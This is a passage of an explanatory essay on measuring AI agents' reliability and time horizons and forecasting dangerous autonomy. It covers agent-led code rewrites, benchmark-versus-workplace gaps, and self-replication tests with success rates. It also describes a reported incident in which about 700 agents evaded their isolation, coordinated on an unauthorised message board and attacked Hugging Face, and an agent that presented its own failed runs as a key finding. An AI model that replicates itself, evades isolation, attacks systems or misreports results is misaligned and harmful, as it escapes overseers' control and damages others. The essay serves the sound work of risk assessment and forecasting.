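In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected that the same tests had failed to catch the bugs Sumner complained of in the old version, so passing them was weak evidence that a million lines of code nobody had reviewed would work. All 19 regressions got past the tests, which supports his objection. "Nobody" is a slight exaggeration, because Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but other copies of Claude did most of the review.

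Rust's compiler provides a check that the old version lacked, but it can't rule out memory errors everywhere because about 4% of the new code is in sections where Rust relaxes its rules. After the merge, the team added 11 rounds of security review and a system that continuously feeds random input to Bun's parsers, which led to about 15 fixes. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

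There is some outside evidence that the result works. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, according to Sumner. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program and took this as convincing evidence that millions of devices were running the Rust version.

### How GitHub's agents rewrote a scaffold

GitHub used agents for an even larger rewrite the same year. They translated the Copilot runtime from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. The runtime is itself a scaffold, because it runs the sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's own coding agents. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, described a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

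Sumner replaced everything at once to avoid writing temporary code to connect the two languages. Toub instead had GitHub's agents replace one component at a time, through 128 separate changes to the live project, and the existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, explains that Toub's main session could start others, each with its own copy of the files and its own agent loop. Fifteen of them worked on the part of the runtime that manages sessions.

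*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the company released 135 versions along the way. Working in small parts limits how far a mistake can spread, because users and tests exercise each component before many others depend on it.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Toub estimated that it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time. But his teammates built the connections to other languages and reviewed the changes (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*), and no person read all of the new code.

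In both projects the engineer decided how to divide the work, what counted as finished and when the process needed to change. Gergely thinks a rewrite like Bun's requires an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will go. The web browser Ladybird met the first two conditions when its founder, Andreas Kling, used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine. Kling chose that part to start with because it was fairly self-contained and had extensive tests. He called the work "human-directed, not autonomous code generation" (quoted by Willison).

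The model's share of the improvement is harder to judge. Measuring it would require repeating one of these rewrites with an older model but the same tests, workflows and engineer. Sumner did not expect even the new model, an early version of Claude Fable 5, to manage the job, and changed his mind a few days in, when much of the test suite began to pass. Kelley, who had no reason to praise the result, had not thought the technology was ready either. But Sumner also writes that without Claude Code's workflows he would have had to build his own scaffold to keep 64 agents running.

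Agents are particularly well suited to rewriting existing software. Engineer's Codex notes that the old program serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss undocumented behaviour. Engineer's Codex considers new software harder because its designers often discover what it should do only by trying it, and until then tests have little to check.

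## How benchmark results compare with real work

Most jobs have nothing like Bun's test suite or METR's automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that posts sharing METR's chart of 50% time horizons often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. To replace them, an agent would have to succeed nearly every time, even when the instructions are incomplete and only a person can judge the result.

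An agent that succeeds half the time can still save work if someone checks its output. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and the person redoes it whenever the agent fails. If checking takes half an hour, the person spends an average of two hours on each delegated task. If checking takes two hours, the average is three and a half hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. If nobody checks, half of the results are wrong and there is no way to know which ones.

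### Whether an agent succeeds every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure outcome consistency, the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If q is the agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is:

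consistency = (2q − 1)²

The score for each task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers average these scores over all tasks. The table compares two imaginary agents that both succeed in 60% of their attempts.

| | Tasks with at least one success in five attempts | Tasks with five successes in five | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 60% of tasks, always fails the rest | 60% | 60% | 1 |
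| Has a 60% chance on every task | 99% | 8% | 0.04 |

People can learn which tasks to give the first agent. The second agent completes nearly every task within five tries, but people can't safely leave any task to it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks were GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 airline problems from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation in which agents can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers left out the other 24 airline problems because they contained errors.

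Newer models scored much higher on average, but outcome consistency remained low for all of them. Even the latest models often failed a task they had solved on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can choose from more ways of solving a problem.

The paper combines consistency with robustness to reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats, and with how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over two years of releases, the combined score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A person therefore can't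 save time by checking only low-confidence results.

This evidence comes from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold. Consistency is also less independent of average success than the paper suggests. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time can't score below 0.96 on consistency, so consistency has to rise as average success approaches 100%. At the 50% time horizon, though, consistency could be anything from 0 to 1.

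Consistency matters more when no one reviews an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it worked unsupervised. On τ-bench, agents most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, an error that a customer might notice before the company did.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents

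OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports success rates for work that the company's own staff delegated. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the rest by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention by a researcher.

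OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents finished tasks without help. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two come from fitting a METR-style curve to each row, using task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale.

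| | Success on 2 to 4 hour tasks | Success on 4 to 8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months METR measured on its own tasks. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed, but that estimate is rough because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

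The rise may not all be due to better agents. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models.

OpenAI's researchers relied heavily on agents despite these failure rates. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time is weak evidence of the quality of the results. There is better evidence that the agents were useful: fewer researchers came to the sessions where several OpenAI teams helped them fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding these sessions. Researchers can usually check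 quickly whether a repaired experiment runs.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and gives more weight to longer tasks, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

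### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that company data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam compares 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with those predicted by benchmarks and forecasts. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows how many times longer each prediction is than the companies' own figures.

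| Source of the prediction | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of the same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress | 111 times | 114 times |
| Benchmark scores of the best models on 1 September, implying 26.7 hours | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes estimated above. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening. The essay's explanation is that benchmark designers choose tasks a program can mark as passed or failed, which leaves out much of what makes real work messy.

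One of the objections in Naam's essay is that the benchmark figure, 26.7 hours, is an indirect estimate and not a METR measurement. It is a time horizon converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. That conversion can mislead when a model is better at some subjects than others. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. But on software engineering, which makes up much of METR's suite, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

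METR's own results suggest a much shorter horizon than the 26.7 hours Naam used. Its figures for Opus 4.6, from February, imply an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached between four and five hours by September. That is about a sixth of Naam's figure, but more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain part of the last row, which compares the best models anywhere with work at OpenAI and Google. Such a lead can't explain the first row, which uses each company's own model. Anthropic has not published data detailed enough to show whether its agents do better on real work.

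Some of the tasks that staff assigned may also have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to fix a fault in a system that the agent can't reach. METR's timed tasks don't have this problem, because at least one person completed each of them. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, and the agent's success on the rest followed METR's curve with a slope of 1, the agent would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed 80% of the time overall. Its 80% horizon would then be a quarter of what it would be without the impossible tasks, while its 50% horizon would be only 30% shorter.

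Researchers may also keep the easy tasks for themselves. Explaining a ten-minute task to an agent can take as long as doing it, so the short tasks they do delegate may be mostly ones they are stuck on. This would lower the success rate on short tasks in particular, and therefore lower the 80% horizon. The Rundown AI's point about task choice suggests an effect that would raise the success rate, because researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more of it. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

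The human times may not be comparable either, because METR measures how long newcomers take. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know its code, a task it estimates at 12 minutes might take a newcomer much longer.

The comparison also lacks a success rate for people. Hamilton's curve for the people METR timed puts their 80% horizon at only about four minutes. This doesn't mean that professionals are unreliable after four minutes, because many of their failures had little to do with a task's length. But a short 80% horizon is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have succeeded at the same work.

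These objections make the ratio of 33 a poor measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate agents' abilities, but there may still be a gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify.

### Work that an employer or client would accept

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks it does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged them by the standard it sets for employees. Each task had a list of requirements, and a model had to meet all of them before Epoch would consider the task ready to automate. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted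 it.

A second round, with six models, followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Their benchmark scores were therefore a poor guide to which model would do this work better. Two Claude models did reach the level of an outside contractor in analysing a data centre.

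If a model met each of 20 requirements 82% of the time, the formula pⁿ gives it about a 2% chance of meeting all 20. But the failures were probably not spread so evenly. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, so the requirements a model still misses may be the hardest ones.

An all-or-nothing standard also makes progress look sudden. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This partly explains why no model passed any task, since Epoch had removed at least one that a model could do.

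Agents have improved much faster on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects that clients paid freelancers for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, according to a reader's comment below the article by Hong and colleagues.

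In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best result had risen more than 16-fold in 13 months, but Fable 5.2's work still fell below a professional's standard on most of the projects.

According to the same comment, 45.6% of the early failures on the index involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. A program can easily detect a missing file, but recognising a poor design usually takes a person.

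### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November report by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that test judgement directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, so the bar must be lower than producing something METR would use. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

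Progress has been slower here than in coding partly because of how models are trained. Reinforcement learning depends on checking each attempt, but it may take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may disagree even then. This also makes progress harder to measure, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised the agents' research judgement and what they called "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but that OpenAI's Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

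### Which failures need which remedy

One of Epoch's examples contains two kinds of failure. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. This was a step error, and a scaffold could have caught it by stopping the experiment when answers came back empty. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, which was an error of judgement that no test would have caught.

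External checks, repairs and voting can reduce step errors such as a wrong refund or a malformed file. They help much less with poor judgement, because repeated attempts by the same model may share it. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, the model included too much information for the graphic to be clear. In the November round, models also relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference makes them poor reviewers of their own designs. Until training improves judgement, a person has to decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good.

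Missing background knowledge can look like either of these problems. An agent may choose the wrong approach because nobody wrote down why the team had rejected it, or because the explanation is in a conversation it can't read. This may be one reason for the low success rate on OpenAI's serving code, though the published figures don't show the cause. A scaffold can help by giving the agent documentation and access to past decisions, without changing the model. If the agent then succeeds, its judgement was not the main problem.

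Employees often start a task with a vague request and settle the details as they see early results. An agent that has to finish unaided must guess what is wanted, and its guess may depend on how the request is worded. This seems to be true of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested with rephrased instructions. Asking a question at the start could prevent such failures, but it would earn the agent no credit on a measure that counts only unaided work.

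Running the same task several times can help separate these causes. Random step errors should produce a mix of successes and failures, while missing knowledge or poor judgement is more likely to make every attempt fail. OpenAI could also record whether each intervention by its researchers corrected a slip, supplied a missing fact, clarified the request or rejected a bad idea. That would show how much of the gap better checking could close.

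## What the measurements imply for timelines to dangerous autonomy

Dangerous autonomy is an AI system's ability to complete, without human help, a long project that could cause severe harm or put the system beyond human control. Evaluators mostly look for three forms of it: an agent that copies itself and keeps itself running, one that automates AI research, and one that sabotages the organisation using it. METR's time horizons can be used to guess roughly when each might arrive, but the guess depends on how long the project is and how serious a mistake would be for the agent.

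### The thresholds evaluators use

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR (formerly ARC Evals) defined autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). An agent with this ability can make money, use it to get more computing power, install its model and scaffold on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. It doesn't have to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone else may already have leaked or stolen them. The limits of such an agent are hard to estimate, since thousands of copies might work for years.

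In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two abilities that METR considers forerunners of an AI takeover. The first was rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evades attempts to shut it down. The second was making AI researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without AI. METR thought a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation of engineering. If checking the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time a researcher would have needed to write it, the researcher can't work ten times faster, even if the AI writes it instantly.

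Anthropic uses a different measure in the July 2026 version of its safety policy, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company will count its progress as dramatically accelerated when overall capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation, and not just growth in computing power, must also be a plausible cause.

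There is no comparable number for sabotage. In a 2025 report, Anthropic assessed the risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and judged it very low but not negligible. METR reviewed that report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR left most sabotage out of its own evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because it had trouble deciding what should count.

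Anthropic and OpenAI now give self-replication less weight than they once did. Anthropic originally planned to require stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate by itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company downgraded this threshold in 2024 and dropped it in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

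### Three generations of replication tests

In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested four agents, running GPT-4 or Claude, on 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than real replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones, such as finding a password in a set of files. They often made sensible plans and got many individual steps right, but could not overcome the difficulties of complex tasks.

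One task was to get a student's university password with a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails. The agent took more than a hundred actions. Early on, it delegated the background research without mentioning the student's university, so the research covered a different person with the same name. The agent then based the email on that person's details.

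RepliBench, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, tested the parts of replication separately: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. An agent that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts meets that standard, if the attempts are independent. An agent with a 7% chance at each of four stages would get through all four about once in 40,000 tries.

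Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in 2026 by telling an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on an isolated network, copy a model and scaffold to it, and start the copy. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
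| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Anthropic's score rose from 16% to 81% in one release, while METR's estimate of the 50% horizon only a little more than doubled. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 1, that much growth in the horizon would have raised a 16% success rate to only about 30%. Each model had fewer than 40 runs, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain. Success on one dangerous task can jump even while the average over many tasks rises smoothly.

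The test was much easier than replication in the wild. Each target had a single, simple weakness and no defences, and the agents did not have to earn money or hide. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, a model that anyone can download, because they had no access to their own.

Copies could also make further copies, though less reliably. One Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9% against a second and 6% against a third. With one try at each target, it would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts. In a separate demonstration, a smaller Qwen model spread through three more rented machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

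Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as only "speculative", because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which predate the models that did best in Air and colleagues' test. Uuk and colleagues also point out that researchers can't responsibly release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see whether it survives, so good evidence about real conditions may never exist, even for newer models.

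METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment inside those companies, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

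### Turning time horizons into dates

Recent models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so suppose the 50% horizon in late 2026 is 40 hours. If a dangerous project would take a skilled person a work year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until the summer of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take a little over 39 months, until early 2030.

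The forecast assumes that horizons keep doubling, that a horizon measured on software tasks also applies to the dangerous project, and that the project requires a 2,000-hour horizon at 50% reliability. The table shows how far the forecast date moves if some of these assumptions are wrong.

| Correction | Doublings | Shift at 3.6 months each | Shift at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon mismeasured by a factor of 2.3 | 1.2 either way | 4 months | 8 months |
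| Project needs 80% reliability, with an 80% horizon ten times shorter | 3.3 more | 12 months | 23 months |
| Horizon 33 times shorter in real work | 5.0 more | 18 months | 35 months |
| Project needs 99% reliability, with constant risk per hour | 6.1 more | 22 months | 43 months |

Even a 33-fold error shifts the date by only a year and a half at the faster rate, because five doublings make up for it. The choice of reliability level matters about as much, and less is known about it. The 99% row assumes that an agent's risk of failure stays constant. With the earlier Weibull curve (k = 0.6), the 99% horizon is over a thousand times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the shift at the faster rate grows from 22 months to 37.

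The 33-fold row also assumes that performance improves at the same speed on real work as on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures for tasks from its own researchers imply that it does not. If the 50% horizon on those tasks starts at 2 hours and 13 minutes and doubles every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 50 months, at the end of 2030. The 80% horizon has hardly risen, so it can't be used to project a useful date.

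### Whether horizons keep doubling

Past extrapolations have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR calculated a deliberately aggressive upper limit of 13 hours and 25 minutes for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's models by April 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 nearly reached that limit in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

Cotra's January forecast also proved too low. She had given an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours at the end of 2026, and recent models have roughly reached that level. Her March forecast of more than 100 hours may prove too high, although METR has changed its tasks since then. She also pointed out that agents had already written a web browser and a compiler, which are very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

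The main argument for a slowdown is that companies can't keep multiplying the computing power they use for reinforcement learning once it takes up a large share of their total. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth in horizons from 2024 to rapid increases in this computing power from a low starting point. Its best guess, early in 2026, was that horizons would return to doubling every seven months by 2027. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no such slowdown yet.

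Growth could also accelerate if AI speeds up the research that lengthens horizons. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. A 2,000-hour horizon then arrives after 16 months, instead of 20 with a constant doubling time. The difference is larger for longer horizons, and under this assumption the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. No real trend can do that, so the assumption is a poor guide beyond the first few doublings.

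### How long a dangerous project has to be

Nobody has measured how long an agent's horizon must be to pose any of the three dangers. The nearest thing to a published minimum is METR's 2025 judgement that a horizon below 20 hours was too short for rogue replication or a tenfold research speed-up. METR reasoned that agents do worse in messy settings than on software benchmarks, noting that they could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. A rogue agent would also have to deal with police and fraud investigators trying to stop it.

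These objections apply to some parts of a dangerous project more than others. Breaking into a computer gives an agent quick, clear feedback, as fixing a program does. Earning money or staying hidden depends on how other people react, and the agent may learn of a mistake too late to correct it. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore likely to predict performance well on the technical steps of replication and poorly on the rest.

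It also matters whether the project can be split into separate pieces. A 2,000-hour project might consist of 50 pieces that would each take a person 40 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing each piece, so its chance of getting all 50 right on the first attempt is less than one in a quadrillion. But if it can tell when a piece has failed and try again, it needs only about 100 attempts on average, provided it is capable of completing every piece.

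So the date when an agent could complete the same project ranges from the present to the 2030s, depending on whether the project splits into pieces and whether the agent can check each one. The Bun rewrite shows that some large projects can be split, but an engineer had designed the process and tests showed which pieces were wrong. A rogue agent would have to design the process and supply the tests itself.

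### Anthropic's research at twice the speed

The effect of AI on AI research can be measured more directly, without a horizon. METR spent 11 weeks in the second half of 2026 examining data from inside Anthropic, and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

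METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes the report's finding that the company had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

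The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to grade. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, used a simple model to calculate that researchers must work nine times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. AI models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's model gives the two equal weight,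 so tripling the rate without extra computing power takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much labour.

The table applies the same steps to METR's other estimates, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
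| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

In 2025, METR also set its threshold for dangerous research automation at a tenfold speed-up. But METR thought then that reaching it would require nearly full automation, and says in its new report that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Either Cotra's figure is too high, or people working closely with AI can reach a tenfold speed-up long before AI works alone.

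Staff reports can't settle this. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its employees, which the company was then using to argue that the risk was very low. METR objected that the sample was small and that earlier research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it.

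Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold of doubled progress. Cotra thinks so based on METR's report, and Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

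### What forecasters expected, and what they expect now

The doubling came sooner than most forecasters had predicted. The essay on METR's horizons included a guess that research would go twice as fast in early 2028, once models had horizons of about six months. If METR's estimate is right, the doubling happened when horizons were about a week. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn do the same.

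*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI research accelerating itself. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario on research speed. But in Naam's comparison, the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times longer than those for work inside OpenAI and Google. The two comparisons involve different companies, and Naam's has the weaknesses described earlier. Both could still be right if AI can greatly speed up research teams that include people while agents remain unreliable on their own.

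Cotra now considers much shorter timelines plausible. If faster research produces models that speed up research further, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive. It would fail if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the labour AI could add, or if computing power for experiments ran short. METR found no such bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

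A sceptic can accept nearly all of METR's data and still expect slower progress. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone can be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for lasting acceleration therefore depends on unreleased models and on evidence the public can't see. Even if progress on benchmarks doubles, progress might increase much less on the open-ended work where agents are still weak.

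None of these forecasts gives a date for a rogue agent that can survive on its own. Faster research would make one possible sooner, but the Anthropic result comes from people and agents working together, and the people caught mistakes that would have ended an unaided run.

### When unreliability gives no protection

An agent that usually fails may seem too unreliable to be dangerous. That is true only if failure costs it something. If an agent succeeds with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in m attempts is:

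chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 6% | 49 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With a 6% success rate in the replication test, Opus 4 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 independent attempts. Retries also put longer tasks within reach. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 1% chance of completing a task of about 266 hours, and 69 attempts give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. At the latest growth rate, the horizon would take ten months to rise from 40 to 266 hours.

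When an agent copies itself, the new copy can try to do the same. The number of copies grows if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. A copy needs about 17 attempts to make a new one at a 6% success rate, but only one or two at 81%.

Independence is a generous assumption here. Retries don't help with tasks that an agent fails every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of those near its horizon. Defenders can also make failure expensive. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability a of raising an alarm that ends the whole effort. The agent's chance of succeeding before that happens is:

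chance of success before an alarm = q / (q + (1 − q) × a)

With a 1% success rate per attempt, the agent is certain to succeed eventually if nobody notices its failures. Its chance is about 50% if defenders notice 1% of failures, 9% if they notice 10%, and 2% if they notice half. An unreliable agent is therefore much easier to stop than a reliable one, but only if someone watches for failed attempts and acts on them.

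In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

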